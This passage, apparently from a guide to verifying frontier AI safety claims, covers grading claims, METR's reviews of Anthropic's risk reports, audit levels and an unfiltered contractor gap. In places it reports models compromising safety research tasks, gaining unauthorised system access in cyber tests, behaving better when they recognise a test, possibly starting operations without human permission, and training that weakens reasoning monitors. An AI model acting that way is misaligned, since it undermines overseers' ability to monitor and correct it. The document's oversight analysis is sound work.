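A signature rule should therefore come with a list of required disclosures, such as which users the filters cover, who is exempt and when someone last checked. Leaving out an exemption would then be a failure in itself. The signatory should face no personal penalty for an honest mistake if they made reasonable inquiries and corrected it promptly. Severe penalties should be only for people who knew the claim was false or deliberately avoided finding out. No list can dictate the wording of judgements such as "the risk is low", but the signatory can at least publish the reviewers' disagreements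 about them, as in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report.

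## Checking a claim from the public record

Most system cards have no signed statement of who checked what, so outside readers have to test the claims themselves, using what the developer and others have published. Samadi (2026) points out in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that such documents let outsiders inspect the developer's claims but do not by themselves verify a model's safety. An outsider can often show that a claim is badly supported, and sometimes that it is wrong, but can rarely prove it true.

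### From a sentence to a grade

The first step is to copy out the exact sentence and split it into parts that could be true or false separately. "Our safeguards block 99% of attacks, so the model is safe to release" contains a measurement and a judgement, and the measurement could be right even if the judgement is wrong. A guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests asking what the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

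Readers can catch some errors just by reading closely. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) want a leading machine learning conference to demand better evidence for safety claims. In their invented example of a well-documented claim, training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%, where they evidently meant "increases".

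An outsider should next check the scope of the claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in real use, which other parts of the system were running, such as monitoring or human review, and what remains uncertain. An outsider should also note the document's date and save a copy, because developers correct their cards. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation attributed to that model because it came from Claude Opus 4.6. A saved copy also helps expose a silent revision, a material change that the developer leaves out of its account of revisions.

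The evidence a reader should look for depends on the type of claim. The table adapts Vishwarupe and colleagues' five types. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and a jailbreak is a trick for getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence needed | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful requests in a standard test | The requests, the instructions for judging answers, the scoring rules and the model version | The requests, the judges' instructions and the reason for the pass mark |
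| Improvement from training | Training with human feedback cut toxic answers by 80% | The training settings, the program that rated answers during training, the test procedure and the original model | The rating program and the test procedure |
| Red-team summary | Outside experts found no help with weapons above the threshold | What the experts tried, which tests they covered, and the threshold with the reasons for it | The experts' procedure and the reasons for the threshold |
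| Controllability | The model resists 99% of jailbreaks | The jailbreaks, the written principles used in training, the scoring rules and the model version | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
| Risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the tests, the testers' qualifications and the scoring criteria | A clear method, and testers from outside the company |

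These types cover tests and the conclusions developers draw from them, but not promises or descriptions of safeguards in operation. To check a promise, a reader needs its original wording and a record of what the developer did. To check a description of a filter, the reader needs the kind of evidence a claim register would record.

Safeguards against biological misuse are especially hard to judge. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report results on shared tests, broken down by category of biological risk, and disclose how often the safeguards block harmless requests. GovAI also warns that there is no agreed way to tell whether such safeguards are effective, so a reader could have all these figures and still not know whether they are good enough.

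Developers have good reason to withhold some evidence, such as test questions about making weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, but want a trusted panel to examine such material in confidence. If even that is impossible, they think the developer should weaken the claim to match what others can check, which they call right-scaling. Readers can do this themselves by writing down the strongest claim the published evidence supports and comparing it with the developer's. They have to take any difference on trust.

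Finally, the reader can grade the claim. The examples below show how "Our filters screen all chats" would earn each grade.

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Published evidence covers the whole claim, and nothing public contradicts it | The developer publishes filter coverage for every product and group of users |
| Partly supported | The evidence covers only part of the claim, or the reader has to take a step on trust | The figures cover customers but not contractors |
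| Unsupported | The developer has published no relevant evidence | There are no figures at all |
| Misleading | The words are accurate, but a missing fact would change what a reasonable reader concludes | The filters check every chat but only keep a log and never block anything |
| False | Public evidence contradicts the words | The developer discloses that some chats bypassed the filters |

It is best to check for contradictions first, then for missing facts, and then to judge how strong the support is. A claim may be true even without support, and wrong figures from the developer can make a false claim look supported.

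Grades also need dates, because new disclosures can change them. In February 2026, nothing public showed which chats Anthropic's classifiers covered, so an outsider could at best have graded the company's sentence about them "partly supported". Since the company's August disclosure about its contractors, the right grade is "false", at least if the sentence was about all of Anthropic's traffic.

### True statements that mislead

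OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model correctly gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Readers could easily have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

However, OpenAI had used an easier form of the test, with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. When it tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the easier form may have been unable to show further improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI had disclosed which form it used, so nothing here suggests dishonesty. But only a reader who knew the test well would have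 seen the problem.

The choice of comparison can also mislead. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models. This showed some progress but not whether the new model's abilities were worrying. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison may favor the model.

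In both cases, readers fill a gap with a natural assumption, such as that a test can distinguish better models from worse ones. To find such gaps, a reader can write down the conclusion a statement suggests and ask what fact would overturn it. That fact may be in another chapter, in a competitor's report on the same test, or in the test's original paper. For example, a developer that reports results only for a model with its safeguards on leaves out how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed them.

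Grading a statement as misleading does not mean calling it a lie, since the public record rarely shows what the drafter intended.

### A claim about Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and summarised the system card's alignment findings in its announcement. It wrote that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse it, was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". It added that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because the two are the same underlying model.

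This passage contains three claims: that the level was low, that it was similar to Opus 4.8's, and that what holds for Mythos 5 also holds for Fable 5. All three are about models released in June, so they are not evidence about Fable 5.1 or 5.2. They also rest on an automated assessment, which may not reflect how the models behave with real users.

"Similar" reports a measurement, and of the five types it is closest to the harmlessness test. A reader would want the test scenarios, the instructions for judging the model's behaviour, the exact versions of both models, and the margin of error. "Low" is a judgement, so the reader needs to know the threshold. The claim about Fable 5 is an inference, so the reader needs some reason to think the differences between the two products do not matter.

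Anthropic published a chart of the overall scores and refers readers to the card for a full description of the assessment. Readers can therefore check whether the summary matches the scores, but they cannot easily check whether the scores are right. For a while, the public could not have repeated the test at all, because Anthropic shut down both models to comply with a US export-control order.

The card also contains contrary evidence. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, highlights tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Simula's researchers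 say these results sit quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

The institute's result does not contradict Anthropic's claim about the overall level. Suppose an assessment averages the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and only one of them changes, from 1% to 7%. The average rises by only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily look "similar" on a chart. The rates behind "seven times more likely" also need checking, since the phrase could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

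The comparison with Opus 4.8 is partly supported, because Anthropic published scores but outsiders would struggle to reproduce them. "Low" is also partly supported at best, since the announcement sets no threshold. The inference to Fable 5 is partly supported too. It is plausible for tendencies such as deception, but the two products have different safeguards, which may change how often they help with misuse, and "will be similar" is a prediction rather than a test result.

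The announcement's paragraph on alignment does not mention the institute's finding. The paragraph may accurately report one assessment, but it is misleading as a summary of how well aligned Mythos 5 is, because someone deciding whether to trust the model with safety research would want to know about the seven-fold increase. Anthropic did publish the finding in the card, where careful readers could find it. The criticism would be weaker if the underlying rates turned out to be tiny.

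### How many claims outsiders can check

Two studies presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, tried to count how many public claims stand up to this kind of scrutiny. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. Of these, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% had no support, and the rest fell in between. Among the safety claims alone, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no support.

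The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where people share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. Most models on Hugging Face are much smaller than the leading developers' flagship models, so these percentages should not be applied to Anthropic's or OpenAI's system cards. Mahule's margin of error for the 38.1%, from 33.5% to 42.8%, is almost exactly what one gets by treating all 412 claims as independent. But claims in the same card often rest on the same tests, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

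*From Claim to Check* covers 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models. Chaudhury assessed whether outsiders could verify each claim using only the information released with it. They could do so directly for about 13 claims, or 21%, with a margin of error of around ten percentage points either way because the sample is small. The most common obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of tests, and no access to the setting in which the developer ran them.

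Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential AI safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They contrast this with most machine learning research, where important results face stricter demands for disclosure. Mahule's figures fit this pattern, but they come from different kinds of documents and do not measure how consequential each claim is.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For example, a report should identify the exact model version, include a sample question, explain how the developer drew out the model's full ability, and state what result would have changed its conclusion. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish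 that body's confirmation instead.

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two reviewers usually scored each test separately, and then all three reviewers settled any disagreements. The companies could comment on the results. The number of criteria that applied varied by test.

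OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the three gave a sample question, a full account of how it drew out the model's ability, or concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so others would probably have scored lower, though developers may have improved since. As McCaslin and colleagues stress, STREAM assesses the reporting and not the quality of the tests, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test.

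### What the ratings of companies measure

Other projects rate whole companies or their policies. SaferAI's scoring of 12 frontier developers' safety frameworks, by Stelling and colleagues, is the most detailed on what developers have committed to do. The lowest score was 8%, for Cohere. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor has already adopted.

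Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which makes any later claim that a risk is acceptable hard to test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective, records whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and may not reflect what companies do. SaferAI has updated its ratings since the paper, most recently in July 2026.

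Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure, from training data to how people use the models. The companies include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but also IBM, which scored highest with 95, and the image company Midjourney, which tied with xAI for last with 14.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, or 40 according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers also added new items, made some old ones stricter, and changed which companies they scored. They had to gather the information on six companies themselves, so they may have missed some of what those companies disclosed.

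The broadest of these ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, including safety frameworks, whistleblowing, benchmark results and military work. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within each area. Only five companies answered the institute's questionnaire.

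A grade in this index reflects more than how careful a company is. The indicators include whether the company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could report all its results accurately and do badly on both. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a convincing false statement could raise a company's grade.

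Ratings can differ widely depending on what they count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score the completeness of documentation for 50 models, and put xAI among the best developers at about 80%. In the same month, xAI came joint last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Both results could be correct, because a company can fill in most of the expected headings and still withhold much of the information that the Index counts.

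These ratings can help a reader decide where to look. A low score for disclosure means the evidence for a particular claim may be missing, and a low score for specificity means the claim may be too vague to test. But a high score does not show that any particular claim is true. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which is about training data, treats checking a disclosure as a separate task from obtaining it. It expresses doubt that existing privacy and consumer protection agencies have enough AI expertise to investigate complaints about misleading disclosures.

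### Statements with nobody in them

Some safety statements cannot be graded because they do not commit anyone to anything. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied the language of 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results for each company, and had collected them all by July 2025.

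They found that the companies presented safety as a duty they shared with users, governments and civil society. Google, for example, wanted guidance from governments but placed companies and developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". It also discussed how users might trust an AI system too much. The companies were much vaguer about accountability and seldom made clear who would face consequences if something went wrong.

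This kind of study depends on interpretation, and one researcher did most of the classifying. The sample was mainly blog-style updates and opinion pieces, where one would expect broad language, so the finding may not apply to system cards. But it fits Stelling and colleagues' finding that it was often unclear in the frameworks who had the final decision.

When a statement describes a shared responsibility, a reader can ask who has promised to do what, and by when. OpenAI has committed to testing its models "before release", which an outsider can check by comparing the test dates, if OpenAI publishes them, with the release date. OpenAI's statement that it is "committed to keeping powerful AI safe and broadly beneficial" can't be checked this way because it contains no specific action or deadline.

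## Checking a claim with access to the company

A reader without access to the company may be able to show that no public evidence supports a claim about its filters, but only someone with access can look at its traffic logs. In an external review, an outside body that has seen non-public material assesses a developer's document. The reviewers can read the blacked-out passages, examine raw results and question the people who run a system. They may also discover what the document leaves out, which readers of the public version can rarely do.

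Sometimes a company finds an omission while preparing for a reviewer. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and that the missed ones contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

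Reviewers can examine the developer's argument or build their own assessment. Suppose a developer argues that misuse is unlikely because its filters caught 99% of dangerous requests in a test. A reviewer of the argument would ask whether the test was realistic and whether the filters run on all chats. An independent assessor would also look for routes to misuse that the developer never considered. Reviewing an argument is quicker, but the reviewer may consider only the dangers the developer listed. A reviewer can also find an argument poor and still believe its conclusion, as METR did in May 2026.

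### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes more than two months of exchanges with Anthropic, starting on August 20. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's autonomy.

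METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, such as that no one had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, but METR had interviewed only one person before it published. That employee's account did not substantially conflict with the company's answers, which is reassuring but weak evidence.

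Claude writes out its reasoning before answering, and developers monitor that text for signs of bad intentions. The text becomes less trustworthy if training rewards or punishes what the model writes there. In its answer on the list, Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

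METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could have misaligned motives that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, though METR thought this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. Anthropic (2025) says its edits after the reviews mostly clarified the existing situation rather than adding safeguards.

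METR considered the redactions justified. At its suggestion, Anthropic added a general description of some redacted evidence about how its models differed. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models but could not directly verify them.

In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

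Anthropic gave METR a revised version on March 3. METR reviewed both versions and recommended its review of the original. If METR had published only its review of the revised version, readers would have had no independent account of what was wrong with the report Anthropic first released.

The May 2026 review was the most critical. Anthropic's February risk report had put the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development at "very low". According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic based this rating mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, broad answer options and framing. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that is hard to spot without the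 individual responses. Anthropic also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed with the conclusion because its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore leave out its main criticism. Anthropic planned changes to the public report, but METR considered them in its updated review and still found the support inadequate.

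### An assessment of four developers

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR made its own assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them very hard to stop.

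The four companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But each company decided which of its non-public information METR could include, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions.

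Any company could also leave silently before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had taken part and left after seeing a damaging private report, the public would not know. This limits what anyone can infer about developers in general from the four that stayed.

METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It avoided inviting comparisons between them, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill may be too quick to dismiss unflattering claims as weak.

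### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15, 2026, that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic had committed to stronger outside assessment the month before. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools.

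Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). METR can then disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* five days after the announcement, but it still followed the old terms. They relied entirely on the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

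The new terms got a harder test on November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

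Anthropic's reason may well be good, since publishing a faster way to do AI research could increase risk. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement instead of the company's. This matters more because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more serious than a miscounted survey answer because a developer uses its thresholds to decide when it needs stronger precautions.

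### Claude's review of a report about Claude

Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the draft. According to The Next Web, the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew, or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes. It appears in the chapter on misalignment, where Mythos 5 was one of the two main models Anthropic assessed.

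Claude pointed out its own conflict of interest and called the chapter candid and largely faithful, but it found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also reported that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had repeatedly failed, and that some tests had leaked into that data. A model that has seen a test in training may do well on it without behaving as well elsewhere.

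Claude's other criticism was that Anthropic had completely blacked out an incident Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude suggested that the company could have published a less specific account instead.

Claude also revealed that the decision to raise the risk rating from "very low" to "low" was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Someone who read only the rating might have assumed that Anthropic's experts agreed. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it still published the report.

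A developer's own model can search far more internal messages than a visiting team could read, and the company does not have to show its secrets to outsiders. The model can also repeat the search whenever the draft changes. The review of the August report shows that this approach can produce specific, unwelcome findings. A person with the same access could check whether the mechanism had failed or what the blacked-out incident involved.

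The model was still not independent of Anthropic, which trained it, chose the question, controlled what it could see and decided whether to publish the answer. Mythos 5 was also helping to judge the evidence about its own alignment, so its reassurance would be weak evidence if it had hidden bad motives. Its criticisms are more useful than its praise, since a person can investigate a reported failure but cannot easily confirm that nothing else is wrong.

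Anthropic could measure how well Claude reviews documents by planting known errors in a draft and counting how many Claude finds. It could also compare Claude's findings with a person's. Suppose the person finds 12 errors and Claude finds ten, including six of the person's 12. Claude has found half of the errors the person found. If it also found about half of all the errors, the draft contains about 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about four. More would remain if both tend to miss the same errors.

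### How much assurance an audit gives

When an organisation says auditors have checked its claims, readers need to know how thorough the check was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them, mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier developers |
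| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine systems and decision-making more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Learn enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's 2025 review probably belongs at AAL-1, because it relied on the company's answers and a single interview. The work inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2. Neither could rule out a determined effort to deceive the evaluators, so an endorsement from METR should not reassure someone who suspects the company of hiding evidence.

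Under the proposal, audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company and choose their own criteria instead of only checking the company's preferred tests. When they could publish only a redacted report, the board and in some cases a regulator would still get the full version. That would help with METR's November assessment, where the public cannot see most of the best evidence.

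Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, like entries in a claim register. For example, METR's November review of the August report would not count as an assessment of Claude Fable 5.1.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR does not charge the companies it assesses. It says that donations provide most of its funding, that it has never accepted money from AI companies, and that it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Losing one developer's goodwill would therefore not bankrupt METR, but it does use significant amounts of free access to the companies' models.

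Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude some METR staff from an audit.

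Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's conclusions. The lack of a veto answers part of the objection, but METR still cannot force Anthropic to change a report, delay a model or continue the arrangement. Gyges is right that METR has much less power than a banking regulator. METR's reviews can still be useful, since the May review included the sort of criticism that a captured reviewer would probably leave out.

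It is harder to know whether METR would reject a developer's main conclusion. It agreed that the overall risk was low or very low in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. This could mean that the risks really were low each time, or that METR is reluctant to contradict a company on the point that matters most.

The choice of what to review matters as much as the choice of reviewer. METR's May review covered only automated research, so it did not check the February report's claims about classifiers, which turned out to be wrong. A developer could get honest reviews of its best chapters while leaving its worst unreviewed, so someone other than its managers should be able to choose what the reviewer examines. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so when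 Anthropic published it.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Three of the proposal's 48 authors work at METR, which would have to meet these standards.

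### Whether the reviewer shares the blame

A reviewer who writes that a risk is very low must be able to defend that claim. METR defended its claim in May by explaining which evidence had persuaded it, even though Anthropic's argument had not. But METR did not vouch for every sentence in the February report, and its agreement does not excuse Anthropic for the miscounted answer.

Reviewers who help write the document can become more responsible for what it says. If the developer adopts a sentence that a reviewer suggested and it turns out to be false, both contributed to the error. Even suggestions that improve the text can make reviewers less detached, because they may be judging their own work. METR's practice of reviewing both the original and the revised version helps, because readers can see what METR thought before the developer acted on its comments.

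A reviewer can also mislead readers by staying silent. Suppose a reviewer endorses a safety report and then learns from a confidential log that the report's description of the filters is false. The reviewer may have promised not to reveal the log, but readers will go on relying on the endorsement. The reviewer should at least be free to withdraw it and to say publicly that confidential evidence has changed their view. A reviewer who accepts terms that forbid even this is partly to blame if readers are misled.

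Reviewers can also mislead people by letting them assume a check was more thorough than it was, as QinetiQ did when it signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading the reports. METR was much clearer in its 2025 review, identifying the evidence it had received and the estimates it could not verify. Ideally, a reviewer would record for each important claim whether they checked it against the company's systems, asked an employee, or took the company's word for it.

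## Finding and correcting published errors

Anthropic's February risk report described the company's filters falsely, and the error stood until the company disclosed the gap in the filters in August. Rewriting one sentence would not have fixed the error, because other published claims depended on that description. The company also had to work out whether anyone had exploited the gap.

### Eleven months without filters

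Outside vendors supply Anthropic with people who talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 of these people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025, when the company first released models with the filters, and April 2026. According to The Next Web, most could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which stopped the filters from blocking anything on these platforms. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the same setting switched off the filters' logs. Nothing that should have raised an alarm reached the people who review suspicious conversations, so they had no evidence of the fault.

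Vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that many vendors could not have screened out even an attacker with limited resources. It added that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

### Which claims were wrong

The February report's sentence about filters working "in real time" was the most obviously inaccurate. The same report listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among Anthropic's protections, but the contractors were in practice exempt from the filters and Anthropic had not vetted them. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a non-binding plan to vet partners before adjusting their safeguards, so that the vetting would make up for the missing protection.

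Other statements also need rechecking. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it had released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, a set of protections that includes the filters. Whether that was true depends on whether the standard allowed unfiltered traffic from contractors.

Accounts of the August report differ on which risk rating Anthropic corrected. The Next Web reports, without naming the category, that the company now considers the risk its models posed in February "low" instead of "very low". thezvi mentions the change while discussing misalignment, which could suggest that Anthropic corrected the misalignment rating. ai.rud.is identifies the corrected rating as the one for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

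The February report supports the account on ai.rud.is. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel kinds "low". thezvi places the correction in section 4.6.1 of the August report, and section 4 is about these weapons, so only the rating for known kinds could have been the one that rose from "very low" to "low". The misalignment rating also rose, but that was a new assessment made after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, not a correction of the February rating.

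Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, which seems to conflict with raising the rating. It may have raised the rating because, in its words, the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic missed this gap for eleven months, so it has less reason to trust its account of the rest.

### Who could have noticed

Anthropic's own teams used the same platforms, so some of its staff probably knew that the internal setting turned off the filters. Whoever managed the vendors knew that thousands of outsiders used the platforms too. The February error could have happened just because no one connected these two facts. Anthropic has since said that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so its drafters may never have asked either group.

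A contractor might have noticed that the model answered questions it should have refused. But someone hired to provoke bad answers could easily assume that Anthropic had turned off the filters on purpose.

### What the search could show

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message in the retained transcripts from the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming by others, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

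The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point, because Anthropic had named a red-teaming job as a likely way in for an attacker. If staff drew their sample of 30 from those 378 transcripts, they had a 95% chance of finding at least one bad transcript only if about 35 or more were bad, so they could easily have missed a few. Reading all 378 would have taken longer but would have been feasible for such a serious question.

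The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to mark. Anthropic could estimate that number by planting known examples among the transcripts.

Anthropic was also reassured that most conversations were short, because it believes serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. thezvi disagrees, arguing that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, in which case a single good answer could make a large difference. If thezvi is right, the length of the conversations is less reassuring than what staff found when they read them.

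### Reasoning that the training program could see

Another error concerned how Anthropic trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program scores each attempt. Anthropic generally keeps the model's written reasoning out of the score so that monitors can still trust that reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed that the scoring program had had access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The company traced the fault to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same fault had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

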